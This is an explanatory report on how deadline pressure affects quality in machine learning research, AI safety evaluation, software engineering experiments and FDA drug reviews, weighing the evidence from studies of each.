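# How deadline pressure changes the quality of machine learning research and safety evaluation

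## What is deadline pressure, and how could it lower the quality of work?

Deadline pressure is the strain people work under when a set date leaves less time than the task needs. Machine learning is the branch of computing in which programs learn from data instead of following hand-written rules. Researchers in the field write papers for the submission deadlines of a few large conferences, and AI companies work towards release dates for their models. A release date also limits how long anyone can test a model for dangerous behaviour before the public starts using it.

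Conference organisers set submission deadlines and hold to them. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) stopped taking papers for its 2027 meeting on 25 September 2026. Under the ICLR author guidelines, someone who uploads the wrong file cannot replace it until the reviews come out. An author who misses a deadline mainly loses time, usually three to five months, before the next big general conference's deadline. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) had its 2026 deadline on 28 January, and NeurIPS had its own on 6 May, according to its *Call For Papers 2026*. Some authors wait less. Computer vision researchers who miss the ICLR deadline can submit to CVPR less than two months later, on 16 November, according to a list of deadlines on the website of the University of Tübingen's computing cluster.

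A four-month wait is short compared with a research career, but long for a student about to graduate or a team that expects a rival to publish first. The organisers seem to worry about what people do to avoid it. ICLR asks authors who are not certain that their whole paper is correct to "please keep working rather than submitting now", and says it most wants "your slow science".

A company sets its own release date and can move it. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reported that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because, its head of safety systems said, the model "didn't quite meet the bar". OpenAI announced the delay a day before its annual developer conference. Governments can also influence the date. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* (Stan, 2026) reported that in June 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI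 to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with customer-by-customer approval of access.

No rule stops a company from releasing a model late, but the company loses whatever it could have earned or won in the meantime. Psychologists study this as a distinct kind of time pressure. *When time is money* tested people under "opportunity-cost time pressure", where they could wait but gave up possible rewards by doing so, and found that most adapted how they made decisions. Outside testers, however, face a hard deadline if their findings are due by the release date, even though the company could move that date.

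### Short schedules and small budgets

Many studies define time pressure as a feeling: people sense that they have too little time for what the task asks of them, as Kuutila, Mäntylä and colleagues (2019), in *Time Pressure in Software Engineering*, found when they reviewed 102 papers. Other researchers measure it from project records. One such measure compares the time a project should need with the time the customer agreed to:

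$$\text{pressure} = \frac{T_{\text{estimated}} - T_{\text{agreed}}}{T_{\text{estimated}}}$$

A test that should take 20 working days but gets eight scores 0.6. The score is only as accurate as the estimate of how long the work should take. If the planners estimate eight days for a job that needs 20, and allow eight, the formula gives zero even though the team is badly rushed. This matters because, according to Kuutila and colleagues, wrong estimates are the usual cause of time pressure in software projects.

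A short schedule also differs from a small budget of hours. A reviewer may have six weeks to judge a paper but only three free hours to spend on it. Ten testers with one week have plenty of working hours but a short schedule. Extra staff can relieve a shortage of hours, but they help much less with a short schedule because some steps have to wait for others. For example, a five-day training run takes five days regardless of how many people are on the team. Brooks' law, a stronger version of this point from software engineering, holds that adding people to a late project makes it later.

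### Speed against accuracy

Faster decisions tend to be less accurate, a well-established pattern called the speed-accuracy trade-off. *The speed-accuracy tradeoff* (Heitz, 2014) traces its measurement in human choices to 1911, when Henmon asked people which of two nearly equal lines was longer and found that accuracy varied with how long they took. Researchers have since found the trade-off in monkeys, bumblebees and ants choosing a nest.

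The standard explanation is that a decision-maker collects noisy evidence bit by bit and stops once the odds in favour of one answer reach some threshold. Hurry lowers the threshold. The statistician Abraham Wald worked out what this costs. For two answers that start out equally likely, and an acceptable error rate ε, the average number of observations needed is approximately

$$N \approx \frac{(1-2\varepsilon)\,\ln\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}}{D}$$

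where D is the average amount by which one observation shifts the logarithm of the odds towards the truth. Someone who stops at odds of 19 to 1 is wrong one time in 20 and needs about 2.65/D observations. Someone who stops at 4 to 1 is wrong one time in five and needs about 0.83/D. The hasty rule saves more than two thirds of the work and makes four times as many mistakes.

Trading accuracy for speed can be worthwhile. If observations take a lot of time or other resources to gather and mistakes do little harm, a low threshold is best. Heitz cites experiments in which people settled close to the threshold that brought them the most reward per unit of time. So the trade-off alone does not show that anyone is hurrying too much. Most of these experiments concern simple choices that people make in seconds or less. A month of safety testing also involves gathering evidence and then committing to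 a verdict, but we should not expect the numbers from these experiments to apply to it.

### Does a little pressure help?

According to the inverted-U account, usually called the Yerkes-Dodson law, pressure makes people more alert and improves their work up to a peak, after which more pressure makes the work worse. Extra time could therefore lower quality, whereas on the trade-off alone it never does. A team would do worse work with no deadline or an impossible one than with a moderately tight one.

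The Yerkes-Dodson law rests on weak evidence, though many managers would recognise the pattern it describes. Yerkes and Dodson studied animals learning under compulsion, work that Hancock and Ganey (2003), in *From the Inverted-U to the Extended-U*, call only tangentially related to human performance under stress. Nor did the original results follow a single curve. *The Temporal Dynamics Model of Emotional Memory Processing* recounts that strong electric shocks worked best when the animals had an easy distinction to learn, and mild shocks when they had a hard one. The psychologist Hebb later drew a single inverted-U curve that left out the difficulty of the task. Corbett (2015), in *From law to folklore*, concludes that the law has no basis in empirical fact and that managers should stop using it to justify keeping staff under stress.

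Evidence from workplaces is mixed. *The Impact of Schedule Pressure on Software Development* (Nan, Harter and Thomas, 2003) found a U-shaped relation between time pressure and both the duration of projects and the effort they took, but no significant effect on software quality. *Reviewing Literature on Time Pressure in Software Engineering and Related Professions* (Kuutila, Mäntylä and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment by Bowrin and King in which performance on auditing tasks fell as time pressure rose, and fell further on the more complex of two tasks. The experimenters acknowledged that a laboratory task may never get dull enough for too little pressure to lower performance.

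The inverted U is best treated as a hypothesis. Many studies cannot test it because they compare only a rushed group with an unrushed group, and showing a rise followed by a fall requires at least three levels of time pressure.

### Three routes from haste to error

People who are short of time can do all the same work faster, skip steps, or switch to a method that needs fewer details.

*Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making* (Payne, Bettman and Johnson, 1986) found that the same people both sped up and slightly changed how they made decisions when time was short. Sixteen students chose between gambles on a screen that hid each payoff and probability in a box. A box opened only while the cursor was inside it, so the software recorded everything each student looked at. Students opened an average of 35.0 boxes per decision with no time limit and 16.7 with a 15-second limit. Under the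 limit, they also spent less time on each box (0.49 seconds, down from 0.67) and gave a slightly larger share of their time to the most likely outcome. They shifted slightly from weighing up each gamble in full towards comparing all the gambles on one outcome at a time. One measure of that shift just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and another passed it.

Ten other students, who had 25 seconds, sped up and showed weak signs of concentrating on the important items, but they kept their method. Payne and colleagues suggest that people under time pressure first work faster, then filter what they look at, and change strategy last. This interpretation is plausible, but it rests on only two small experiments.

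Changing strategy under time pressure can be the right choice. In computer simulations by the same researchers, a rule that weighs every detail of every option did best when it had time to finish. Under the tightest time limit, its accuracy fell from 1.0 to 0.2 in one setting because time ran out before it had reached some of the options. A cruder rule, which checks all the options on the most important feature, strikes out those that fail, and then moves to the next feature, fell only from 0.69 to 0.56. But in the eye-tracking work of *How Time Pressure Amplifies Framing Effects in Risky Decision-Making*, people under time pressure searched less information and were swayed more by whether a choice was worded as a gain or a loss.

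Checking is the easiest step to drop because nothing visibly breaks without it. Gonthier (2023), in *Should Intelligence Tests Be Speeded or Unspeeded?*, notes that slow answers to hard problems often reflect time spent verifying the answer. He also ran an experiment with Raven's matrices, a test in which people work out the missing piece of a pattern. Even a mild time limit, which left everyone enough time to finish at a leisurely pace, made people hurry from the first puzzle, and more than they needed to. Accuracy dropped by about a third of a standard deviation, and the drop remained after he accounted for how long each answer took. For people planning an evaluation, this means that a deadline can do harm even when it allows enough time for the work.

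Some shortcuts are deliberate. Austin's mathematical model in *The Effects of Time Pressure on Quality in Software Development* describes developers who care about quality but fear for their careers if they miss a deadline. They take shortcuts when they worry more about missing the deadline than about the resulting defect. In the model, adding slack to the schedule does not always preserve quality. According to Kuutila and colleagues, Austin advised setting aggressive deadlines and making it acceptable to miss them.

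It is less clear how long this damage lasts. In the 15-second experiment, the limit reduced students' accuracy mainly in the first half of the session, and by the second half they did about as well with the limit as without it. Researchers who meet several conference deadlines a year have had similar practice working under time pressure, but testers who face an unfamiliar model may not have.

### What counts as quality

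For a paper, quality means first that its claims are correct, and then that it is reproducible, so other people can obtain the reported result from the paper, its code and its data. ICLR recommends but does not require a paragraph on reproducibility. Reproducing a result is difficult partly because every training run starts from a random seed, a number that fixes its chance elements, and a result that holds for one seed may not hold for the next. Repeating runs with different seeds takes time, which makes it an obvious thing to cut in the last week before a deadline.

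A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Its scores should be accurate, meaning close to what careful repetition would give, and comparable, meaning that every model was tested under the same conditions. An accurate score can still be useless for comparison, for instance if one model had five attempts at each question and another had one.

Pre-deployment evaluation tests a model's dangerous abilities, behaviour or safeguards before release. The evaluation window is the time between the testers' first access to the model and the date when their findings are due or the model comes out. Testers often receive a checkpoint, a version of the model saved during training, which may differ from the released version. Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make the model misbehave or its safeguards fail. Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability through better prompts,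 tools, agent software or further training. The developer reports tests and known risks in a system card, a document it publishes with the model.

A good safety evaluation finds the problems a model has and makes clear how uncertain the testers are about the rest. If testers get a model to do something dangerous, they have shown that it can, but if they fail, the model may lack the ability or they may have needed more time. A report that they found nothing therefore means little unless the reader knows how long they looked and how hard they tried. Effectiveness, the total number of problems testers find, also differs from efficiency, the number they find per hour. A hurried team can easily be efficient while missing most of the problems.

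### Why the cause is hard to pin down

If rushed projects contain more errors than unrushed ones, haste may have caused the errors. But bad design may also have caused both the errors and the delays that led to the rush. This would be a selection effect, meaning that rushed and unrushed projects differed before the deadline affected them. The concern is serious in software, since Kuutila and colleagues cite an estimate that 60 to 80% of projects overrun.

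Researchers have linked unusually long audits with many errors in the companies' original reports. In a 2017 review, Kuutila and colleagues take this as a hint that auditors catch less fraud when time is short. But messy accounts also take longer to audit, which alone would produce the same correlation.

Selection effects can hide the harm from deadline pressure as well as exaggerate it. Important questions attract several teams at once, each hurrying to be first, and those teams may be more skilled and better funded than most. Their papers could look better than unhurried papers on minor questions even if rushing lowered their quality. The timing of deadlines also makes comparisons harder. A January deadline follows the winter holidays and a September one follows the summer, when interns come and go, so papers from the two dates differ in who did the work as well as in how rushed they were.

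The best remedy is to give similar people the same task and randomly assign how much time each gets. Experimenters set the limit themselves because, as Heitz explains, when people choose their own pace, the time they take reflects both how hard the task is and how cautious they feel. Nothing else should change along with the time limit. *The BCD of response time analysis in experimental economics* warns that a second change may interact with the first. When time can't be assigned at random, the next best option is to study an outside event that moves a deadline for reasons unrelated to the work, such as an extension for every author.

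The judges should not know which work was rushed. They should also count unfinished work, because a deadline can hide the weakest projects and make the rest look better. The requirement that is probably hardest to meet applies only to safety tests, where the judges need an independent way to know what the testers should have found, either from flaws planted in advance or from a much longer examination of the same checkpoint.

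## What do studies of software teams show about errors under time pressure?

Software engineering researchers have run some of the experiments that machine learning lacks. They have given people the same task with different amounts of time, and have planted bugs in a program so they knew what testers should find. Other researchers have followed hundreds of commercial projects. Most of this work links time pressure with lower quality, but the evidence is more limited than summaries of it suggest.

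The fullest summary is the 2019 review by Kuutila and colleagues. Only 13 of its 102 papers measured actual outcomes and tested them statistically. The reviewers count nine that found lower quality under time pressure, three that found higher quality and two that had no data on quality. On efficiency, they count nine papers in favour of time pressure and two against.

### Checking the count

The quality figures add up to 14, one more than the number of papers. All three papers that found the reverse are also among the nine, because each reported conflicting results. The count also leaves out two papers. Hale and colleagues did not find more defects on rushed projects, and Nan, Harter and Thomas (2003) found no significant effect on quality. So nine papers contain some sign of harm and two contain none. The efficiency count includes one paper twice, so eight papers are in favour, not nine.

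Some of the nine are weak evidence. In two, the drop in quality was so small that chance alone would produce one like it more than a third of the time. In another, researchers used eye tracking to count how often people's gaze rested on the information while they chose which software to acquire, which is a measure of attention more than quality.

A study of 66 projects by Nan and Harter is hard to interpret because the review's text and table appear to conflict. In the text, quality has a correlation of −0.51 with budget pressure and +0.51 with schedule pressure, which would mean that tight budgets went with worse software and tight schedules with better. The table shows the opposite. The two agree only if "quality" here means defects per unit of code, so that a higher number is worse. Either way, the figures are simple correlations that don't account for other differences between projects.

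The remaining five papers give fairly clear evidence of harm. Kuutila and colleagues suspect that quality falls mainly because people spend less time on the work, rather than because pressure makes them worse at it.

### Hurried testers

In the best-known experiment, reported in *More Testers*, Mäntylä and Itkonen (2012) planted 24 bugs in one set of features of a text editor, which also had real bugs, and asked 130 students at Aalto University in Finland to test it by hand. One group of 79 had two hours. The other 51 took as long as they liked, averaging 9.87 hours.

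Hurried students found fewer bugs on average than unhurried students (7.58 against 11.28), but more than three times as many per hour (3.79 against 1.14).

Mäntylä and Itkonen then asked how a manager should divide a fixed number of testing hours. They grouped students at random into imaginary teams, whose members never spoke to each other, and counted the different bugs each team had found. Teams of five hurried testers found an average of 19.32 bugs in ten combined hours, 71% more than one unhurried tester found in almost the same time. Two hurried testers found slightly more bugs than one unhurried tester, in 59% fewer total hours.

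Several testers do well because they notice different things. If one tester has a chance $r_i$ of finding bug number $i$, then $n$ testers working independently will find on average

$$F(n) = \sum_i \left[1 - (1 - r_i)^n\right]$$

different bugs. A bug that each tester has a 10% chance of finding has a 41% chance of turning up when five people look. But if a bug takes four hours of patient work to reach, a two-hour tester has no chance of finding it, and adding more two-hour testers doesn't help.

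A large team also reports the same bug many times. Leaving duplicates aside, 69% of the reports from five hurried testers described real bugs, compared with 73% for one unhurried tester. The team's figure drops to 42% if each duplicate counts as a wasted report. When duplicates are counted this way, two unhurried testers do slightly better than teams of four to ten hurried ones on a score that combines the share of bugs found with the share of useful reports.

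The experiment doesn't show that time pressure makes people better at finding bugs. Testers probably find the easy bugs first whether or not they have a deadline, so the first two hours of a ten-hour test may also be its most productive. The 71% doesn't isolate the effect of time pressure either, because the comparison changes both the number of testers and the time each of them had. When the number of testers was equal, those with more time found more bugs, with five unhurried testers finding 25.41 between them.

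The groups also took the course in different years. The hurried students worked in a classroom with staff present, while the others worked on their own and reported their own hours. More of the unhurried group had professional testing experience (43% against 21%), although the average amount was small in both groups.

### Reviewing requirements and writing tests

A later experiment fixed several of these problems. Mäntylä, Petersen and colleagues (2014), in *Time Pressure*, had 54 students read the requirements for a cash machine and then for a web shop. The students had to list the faults in each document and draft test cases for the system. Most took part twice, once under time pressure and once without, which gave 97 observations.

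The researchers created time pressure with a bonus instead of a fixed time limit. In the rushed condition, they multiplied a student's points by 1.8 for finishing in five minutes, and the multiplier fell by 0.02 for each extra minute, down to 0.2 at 85 minutes. The bonus gave everyone the same reason to speed up, whereas a fixed limit can leave fast workers unhurried and make slow ones give up.

| | Under time pressure | Without time pressure |
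|---|---|---|
| Faults found in the requirements | 4.32 | 4.77 |
| Faults found per hour | 5.90 | 4.33 |
| Test case score | 23.61 | 23.50 |
| Test case score per hour | 32.51 | 22.74 |

Both hourly rates rose clearly, but neither total changed by a statistically significant amount. The experiment is too small to show that moderate pressure does no harm, though people sometimes cite it as evidence of that. The data are consistent with anything from a moderate loss to a small gain in faults found. Students who spent longer found more faults (a correlation of 0.43), while those who felt more rushed did not find fewer. Mäntylä and colleagues conclude, as the review does, that the loss comes from having less time.

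The experiment did not measure whether the rushed students missed more serious faults. The stakes were also low, since the whole exercise was worth 3.6% of the course points. Students who had reviewed requirements before found more faults under time pressure than without it (5.0 against 4.5), while students new to the task found fewer (4.0 against 4.9). That fits results from chess and accounting, where experts cope better with time pressure, but the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant.

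Time pressure might also change which tests people write. *Cognitive Biases in Software Engineering* (Mohanani, Salman and colleagues, 2017) defines confirmation bias as the tendency to pay more attention to information that agrees with what we already believe. In testing, it leads people to write tests that show the code working instead of tests that might break it. Salman and colleagues asked 42 graduate students to write test cases with or without time pressure. *Racing Against the Clock* (Edbert, Codabux and Verdecchia, 2025) reports that the students tended to write confirming tests, but that time pressure did not notably increase this tendency. With only 42 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

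### When people can't speed up

Topi and colleagues asked people to write database queries, which are short pieces of code that retrieve records, under different time limits. According to Kuutila and colleagues, people with tighter limits wrote fewer correct queries in total and no more per minute. Topi and colleagues suggest that their subjects had no good way to work faster.

Mäntylä and colleagues attribute the difference to the type of task. A tester who stops a bug hunt early still has the bugs found so far, but a query is either right or wrong, so a half-finished one is worth nothing. They advise managers not to put time pressure on complex work that must be exactly right, such as programming an encryption algorithm.

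This explanation is plausible but rests on few experiments. It also doesn't mean that harder tasks suffer more. In the query experiment, correct answers clearly dropped for the simple task (p < 0.001), while the drop for the complex task could have been due to chance (p = 0.13).

### Evidence from real projects

Laboratory tasks last a few hours. For longer work we have to rely on company records, where nobody assigns the deadlines at random.

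Cataldo analysed more than 200 projects at a globally distributed organisation and counted the defects found during integration and testing. Kuutila and colleagues report that the expected number of defects was 47.1% higher at the highest value of his time-pressure measure than at the lowest. But he measured pressure by how much the number of finished tasks varied from month to month. A project that rushed after a slow start would score high, and so might one that had to start again because of a bad design. In a related study of 1,195 features of a single large system, Cataldo and Herbsleb found that each extra week was associated with a 0.8% lower likelihood that a feature would fail when developers combined it with the rest of the system.

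In a case study of a telecom company, time pressure was the stated root cause of 40% of defects. The share was 70% for algorithmic defects, where the code used a wrong or inefficient method, and 17% for functionality defects, where a required function was missing or did the wrong thing. These figures depend on people's judgement of what went wrong, and they could all be too high because blaming a lack of time is more comfortable than admitting a mistake. That bias would not obviously explain why people blamed time pressure four times as often for algorithmic defects as for functionality defects.

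Poor work can also cause time pressure. Ebert and Jones, whom the review quotes, point out that software with too many defects can't leave testing because it doesn't work.

Edbert and colleagues avoided part of this problem by studying releases that follow a fixed schedule. They examined 371 releases from eight open-source projects, including Django, Kubernetes and Home Assistant. They ran SonarQube on each day's latest version of the code. This program looks for bad coding practice and estimates how many minutes fixing it would take. Programmers call this backlog technical debt. In some projects the debt grew before more than half of the releases, while in others it stayed roughly level. Code changes and bug reports also became more frequent near some deadlines.

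Total debt will rise whenever a project adds code, even if the new code is no worse than the old. Edbert and colleagues cite earlier work on 66 Java projects, in most of which total debt grew over time, while debt relative to the size of the program usually fell. So a rise before a release may mean only that developers were writing more code. The deadlines were also fairly lenient, since Jenkins has a release every Tuesday and a feature that isn't ready can wait a week.

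After Firefox switched to more frequent releases, the number of bugs did not go up, but the number that developers described as "showstoppers" did, according to the 2017 review by Kuutila and colleagues. Mäntylä and colleagues report that the project also hired extra testers and cut back on regression testing, in which testers check that old features still work after a change.

Projects also show problems that appear after the deadline. Most of the planning models in the 2019 review assume that shortening a schedule increases the total amount of work, although most experiments find that people under pressure get more done per hour. Both can be true, because the experiments end when the students hand in their papers and so leave out the repairs a company has to make after it ships. In another telecom company, a tight budget ruled out a proper fix for one technical problem, so at least 12 teams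 each built the same cheap patch.

### Can impossible deadlines improve quality?

To reduce corner-cutting, Austin advises setting aggressive deadlines and letting people miss them, rather than the usual remedy of allowing more time. This advice follows from the model in *The Effects of Time Pressure on Quality in Software Development*.

The model has two developers who work for the same manager. Each has a probability $p$ of getting an unrealistic deadline, and neither knows what the other got. A developer with a realistic deadline does good work on time. One with an unrealistic deadline must either admit to being late or take a shortcut that the manager can't detect. A developer who is late while the colleague appears to be on time suffers a career penalty $C$. If one of them takes a shortcut, both suffer a smaller penalty $Q$, because bad software reflects badly on everyone.

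Suppose a developer has an unrealistic deadline and expects the colleague to be honest. The colleague will be on time with probability $1-p$, so admitting to a delay costs $(1-p)C$ on average. A shortcut costs $Q$. Honesty is the cheaper choice when

$$p \ge 1 - \frac{Q}{C}$$

With a career penalty of 4 and a quality penalty of 2, the threshold is reached when 50% of deadlines are unrealistic. At 40%, the expected penalty for honesty is 2.4, more than the quality penalty, so developers take the shortcut. At 60%, it falls to 1.6, because a developer who admits to being late will probably not be the only one. Adding unrealistic deadlines therefore produces more shortcuts up to the threshold, above which, in theory, developers stop taking them.

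The argument's weak point is that it relies on each developer expecting the other to be honest. If each expects the other to cut corners, both will, even above the threshold. Austin assumes they settle on the outcome that is better for both.

*Impact of time pressure on software quality* (Basten, Müller and colleagues, 2021) was the first test of the model and used those same penalties. In one experiment, 48 students only had to choose between honesty and a shortcut, over 48 rounds. In the other, 124 students wrote simple web pages over 11 rounds. Real money depended on the penalties in both. The paper reports how often people took a shortcut under an unrealistic deadline. Its counts can also be used to calculate the share of all tasks that ended in a shortcut, which is what a customer would care about.

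| Experiment | Chance of an unrealistic deadline | Shortcuts, as a share of unrealistic deadlines | Shortcuts, as a share of all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices only | 40% | 75% | 30% |
| | 60% | 42% | 25% |
| | 75% | 44% | 33% |
| | 90% | 21% | 19% |
| Web pages | 40% | 58% | 26% |
| | 50% | 45% | 24% |
| | 70% | 37% | 27% |
| | 90% | 40% | 36% |

Basten and colleagues see support for Austin in their results, and people became more honest about unrealistic deadlines as these became more common. But the sudden switch at 50% did not happen. When students did real work, the share of tasks that ended in a shortcut was highest when 90% of deadlines were unrealistic. They were tempted to take shortcuts more than twice as often, which outweighed their greater tendency to resist.

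The statistics for the web-page experiment are weak too. The significant result depends on counting 904 decisions as independent, though 124 people made them, each deciding several times. A test based on pairs of students found no significant trend (p = 0.17).

A manager who tried this would also have to accept that most tasks finish late. Austin argues that people take fewer shortcuts when they can admit to a delay without looking worse than their colleagues, and that part of the argument seems worth keeping. A manager can encourage this openness directly, without setting false deadlines.

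Unallocated time is a gentler alternative. Staudenmayer and colleagues studied a large software company that added a buffer period after every few weeks of development, when coding stopped and managers assigned no tasks in advance. Teams used the time to reflect and deal with surprises. Kuutila and colleagues report that the teams then kept to their schedules better and met their release dates. Open buffer time may work better than padding hidden in an estimate, which developers can use up by working more slowly or adding features nobody asked for. However, this was a case study of one company, and the reported benefit concerns schedules, so it isn't evidence that the software had fewer bugs.

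### Teams that use AI coding tools

AI coding tools should relieve time pressure by making programming faster. *Specification-Driven Development as the Foundation of AI-Native Enterprise Software Engineering* (2026) cites one experiment in which developers using GitHub Copilot, which suggests code, finished a set task 55.8% faster. In another, with 151 participants who were nearly all professionals, median completion time fell by 30.7%.

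The effect of AI tools on quality is less clear. *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026) reports that Xu and colleagues associated adopting AI tools with more rework and review effort, while Borg and colleagues found no significant difference when developers later had to maintain the code. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) tracks the problems introduced by 302,600 AI-written code changes in 6,299 repositories and concludes that teams need stronger quality checks.

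None of these studies varied the deadline, so they can't show whether AI tools reduce the harm from rushing or add to it. Teams that use AI to write code faster may instead run short of time to check it. Fawzy and colleagues collected 518 first-hand accounts from people who build software mainly by instructing an AI. Most saw the resulting code as unreliable, and they did little or no checking. People who choose this way of working for its speed may be less careful to begin with, so the accounts don't show that the tools made them less careful.

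### Which tasks suffered most, and research code

Time pressure seems to do the most harm to work that has to be exactly right. The query experiment and the telecom defects both suggest this, although the experiment used a laboratory task and the telecom evidence relies on people's own explanations. Time pressure does less harm to searches for many separate problems, at least when several people search independently.

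Checking is also vulnerable because testing comes just before release, so delays in any earlier stage leave less time for it. In a survey of 226 people about software reviews, 75% named time pressure as an obstacle. Developers at four companies avoided pair programming when a release was near. Interviews behind several of the simulation models describe teams that skip code reviews, unit tests and documentation.

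Much research code is in the vulnerable group because a training procedure or a scoring script for a safety test has to follow the right method, and a mistake in it often produces a believable number instead of a crash. Missing functions are easier to notice, which may be part of why hurried telecom engineers let fewer of them through. Customers also tell a company when its software fails, but a researcher may never learn that a script's scores are slightly wrong, so errors could last longer in research code even if hurry creates them at the same rate.

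The effect sizes probably don't carry over to machine learning research. Most of the experiments used students working for a few hours on well-defined tasks, whereas researchers before a deadline may work for weeks on code whose correct output nobody knows. The advantage of several hurried testers is especially uncertain for safety tests. It should hold for problems that testers can find in a short session, such as a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards on the first day, but not for problems that take one person a week of building tools to uncover.

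## What happened when drug reviewers and scientists had to hurry?

Most of the software experiments lasted a few hours, and company records rarely show what harm a rushed product did later. Drug regulation and structural biology, the study of the shapes of proteins and other large molecules, have better records. US regulators track drugs for years after approving them, and a public database scores protein structures on common scales. But nobody assigned time limits at random in either field, so the rushed work may have differed from the rest in ways other than time pressure.

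### The clock at the US drug agency

Until 1992 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could take as long as it liked to review a new drug, and critics complained that it was too slow. Congress then passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act. Drug companies paid fees that the agency could spend on more staff, and in return the agency accepted deadlines. From the date a company applied, the FDA had 12 months to review a standard drug and six to review a "priority" drug, one that clearly improved on existing treatments or had no satisfactory alternative. In 1997 the standard limit dropped to ten months.

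The agency had to decide on nine in ten applications on time or risk losing tens of millions of dollars in fees. An application that missed its deadline couldn't count towards that target, so reviewers had a strong reason to finish just before the deadline and much less reason to hurry just after it.

Approval dates are bunched, as these incentives would lead us to expect. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) covers 1,034 drugs that the FDA approved between 1950 and 2008. Under the clock, a priority drug still waiting in month six was about eight times as likely to be approved that month as one still waiting in month four. The approval rate stayed high in month seven, fell to a twelfth of its month-six level by month eight, and rose again in month nine. Before the clock existed, approvals were less likely in month six than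 in month four or month eight.

The best evidence that deadlines caused approvals to cluster comes from standard drugs, whose review deadline changed from 12 months to ten. Under the 12-month deadline, approvals peaked in month 12 and were uncommon in month ten. After the change, approvals in month ten became far more likely.

The law seems to have achieved its main aim. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* (KFF Health News, 2008). The extra staff probably account for some of that drop.

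### Safety problems after approval

To see whether the rush did harm, Carpenter and colleagues studied 337 drugs from the years after 1992. They compared drugs the FDA approved in the last two months before the deadline with drugs it approved at any other time. They looked for later signs of trouble, such as a new black-box warning, which is a prominent safety warning on a drug's label.

| Later event | Near-deadline drugs compared with others | Approximate 95% range |
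|---|---|---|
| New black-box warning | 3.27 times the odds | 1.2 to 8.7 |
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 6.92 times the odds | 1.5 to 32 |
| Safety alerts | 1.7 times as many | 1.1 to 2.6 |
| Discontinued dosage form | 1.54 times the odds | 0.8 to 2.9 |

The ranges are calculated from the paper's standard errors. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Odds 3.27 times as high for near-deadline drugs would mean that about 15% of them later received a black-box warning if 5% of other drugs did.

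The figure for withdrawals is the most dramatic but also the least certain, because withdrawals are rare. The result for discontinued dosage forms was not statistically significant, and discontinuation is a poor measure of safety anyway, since companies often drop products because of low demand.

The analysis controlled for the disease, the drug's priority status, the company's experience, the number of earlier drugs for the same disease and the year. It couldn't control for whatever made reviewers slow on a particular drug. A drug with an excellent safety record may be approved quickly, while one with a worrying trial result may take until the deadline. Drugs approved near the deadline would then be riskier even if nobody rushed. However, the comparison group also includes drugs whose reviews overran the deadline. These may have been the hardest cases, which would make the near-deadline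 drugs look safer by comparison.

Carpenter and colleagues also compared near-deadline drugs with drugs that had reached the same point in their review before 1992, when no deadline was approaching. The results were similar. The comparison is a useful check, though methods for detecting side effects improved between the two periods.

Their suggested explanation is that reviewers usually settle the label last, including the warnings and the list of patients who shouldn't take the drug. If earlier steps overrun, reviewers have to finish the label in whatever time is left. A drug that is safe for most people can then reach patients whom a better label would have warned against taking it. In a 2003 survey by government inspectors, FDA staff said they had too little time to debate applications. The inspectors shared their concern that deadlines led the agency to "rush to finalize drug labels at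 the end of the process".

Outside advisers, who help the agency judge difficult applications and discuss risks in public, may also have played a smaller role. Drugs reviewed under deadlines were less likely to go before an advisory committee than earlier drugs. Drugs approved near their deadlines seemed even less likely to do so, but that difference was statistically significant in only one of two analyses. Carpenter and colleagues did not test whether hurried labels or the lack of a committee meeting caused the later safety problems.

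If they are right about labels, hiring more reviewers would have helped only partly, because the label depends on the rest of the review. AI developers face a similar problem with system cards, which can't be finished until the test results come in. The incentives are also similar, because people notice a late decision immediately, while the harm from a poor one may take years to appear and may never be traced to the rush.

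The FDA has much more power than most people who test AI models. A company can't sell a new drug without its approval, and a reviewer who has run out of time can often meet the deadline by sending the application back. Outside testers of AI models generally can't block a release or send a model back. FDA reviewers also start with results from human trials that typically last five to ten years, while a safety tester may have to produce most of the evidence during the evaluation. We therefore can't use the odds in the table to estimate how many problems a rushed model evaluation would miss.

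### The dispute over the data

Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn published an earlier version of the finding in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in March 2008, and the FDA immediately disputed it. Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed* (2008) reported that the agency could not reproduce the numbers. Douglas Throckmorton, a senior FDA official, also said the agency approved the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline.

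By July, Carpenter had corrected the figures. He admitted that his team had "omitted four or five of the black box warnings" (KFF Health News, *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, 2008), but said that many were also missing from the FDA's own records. He released his raw data with a 151-page memo.

The original paper reported serious safety problems in 14% of near-deadline drugs and 3% of the others. The corrected figures were 15% of 88 near-deadline drugs and 5% of 226 others, so near-deadline drugs had about three times the risk of the others, rather than nearly five times.

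Those percentages represent about 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other. If four of the 13 were counted by mistake, a simple test would no longer find a statistically significant difference, so a dispute over a few warnings matters.

Throckmorton's objection is harder to assess. Only 28% of the drugs in the corrected figures counted as near-deadline, which doesn't fit with "the vast majority". The two sides probably defined the deadline or the approval date differently. If the FDA did approve most drugs at the last minute, the rest would be a small and unusual comparison group.

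Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, cite two papers that challenge the robustness of the original 2008 findings, one by Nardinelli, an FDA economist, with Lanthier and Temple, and the other by Schick and colleagues. In 2012, Carpenter and colleagues used data from a longer period and tried many other statistical models, none of which linked late approval to significantly fewer safety problems. But their paper shares a lead author with the 2008 paper and draws on much of the same history, so it isn't an independent confirmation. Late approvals probably did lead to more safety problems, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

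### Rushing before the holidays

Cohen and colleagues studied dates that were not official deadlines. Across the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea, 18.6% of drug approvals came in December, about two and a half times the average for the other months. Approvals also rose in the last ten days of each month. They jumped before Thanksgiving only in the United States, and before Lunar New Year only in Asia.

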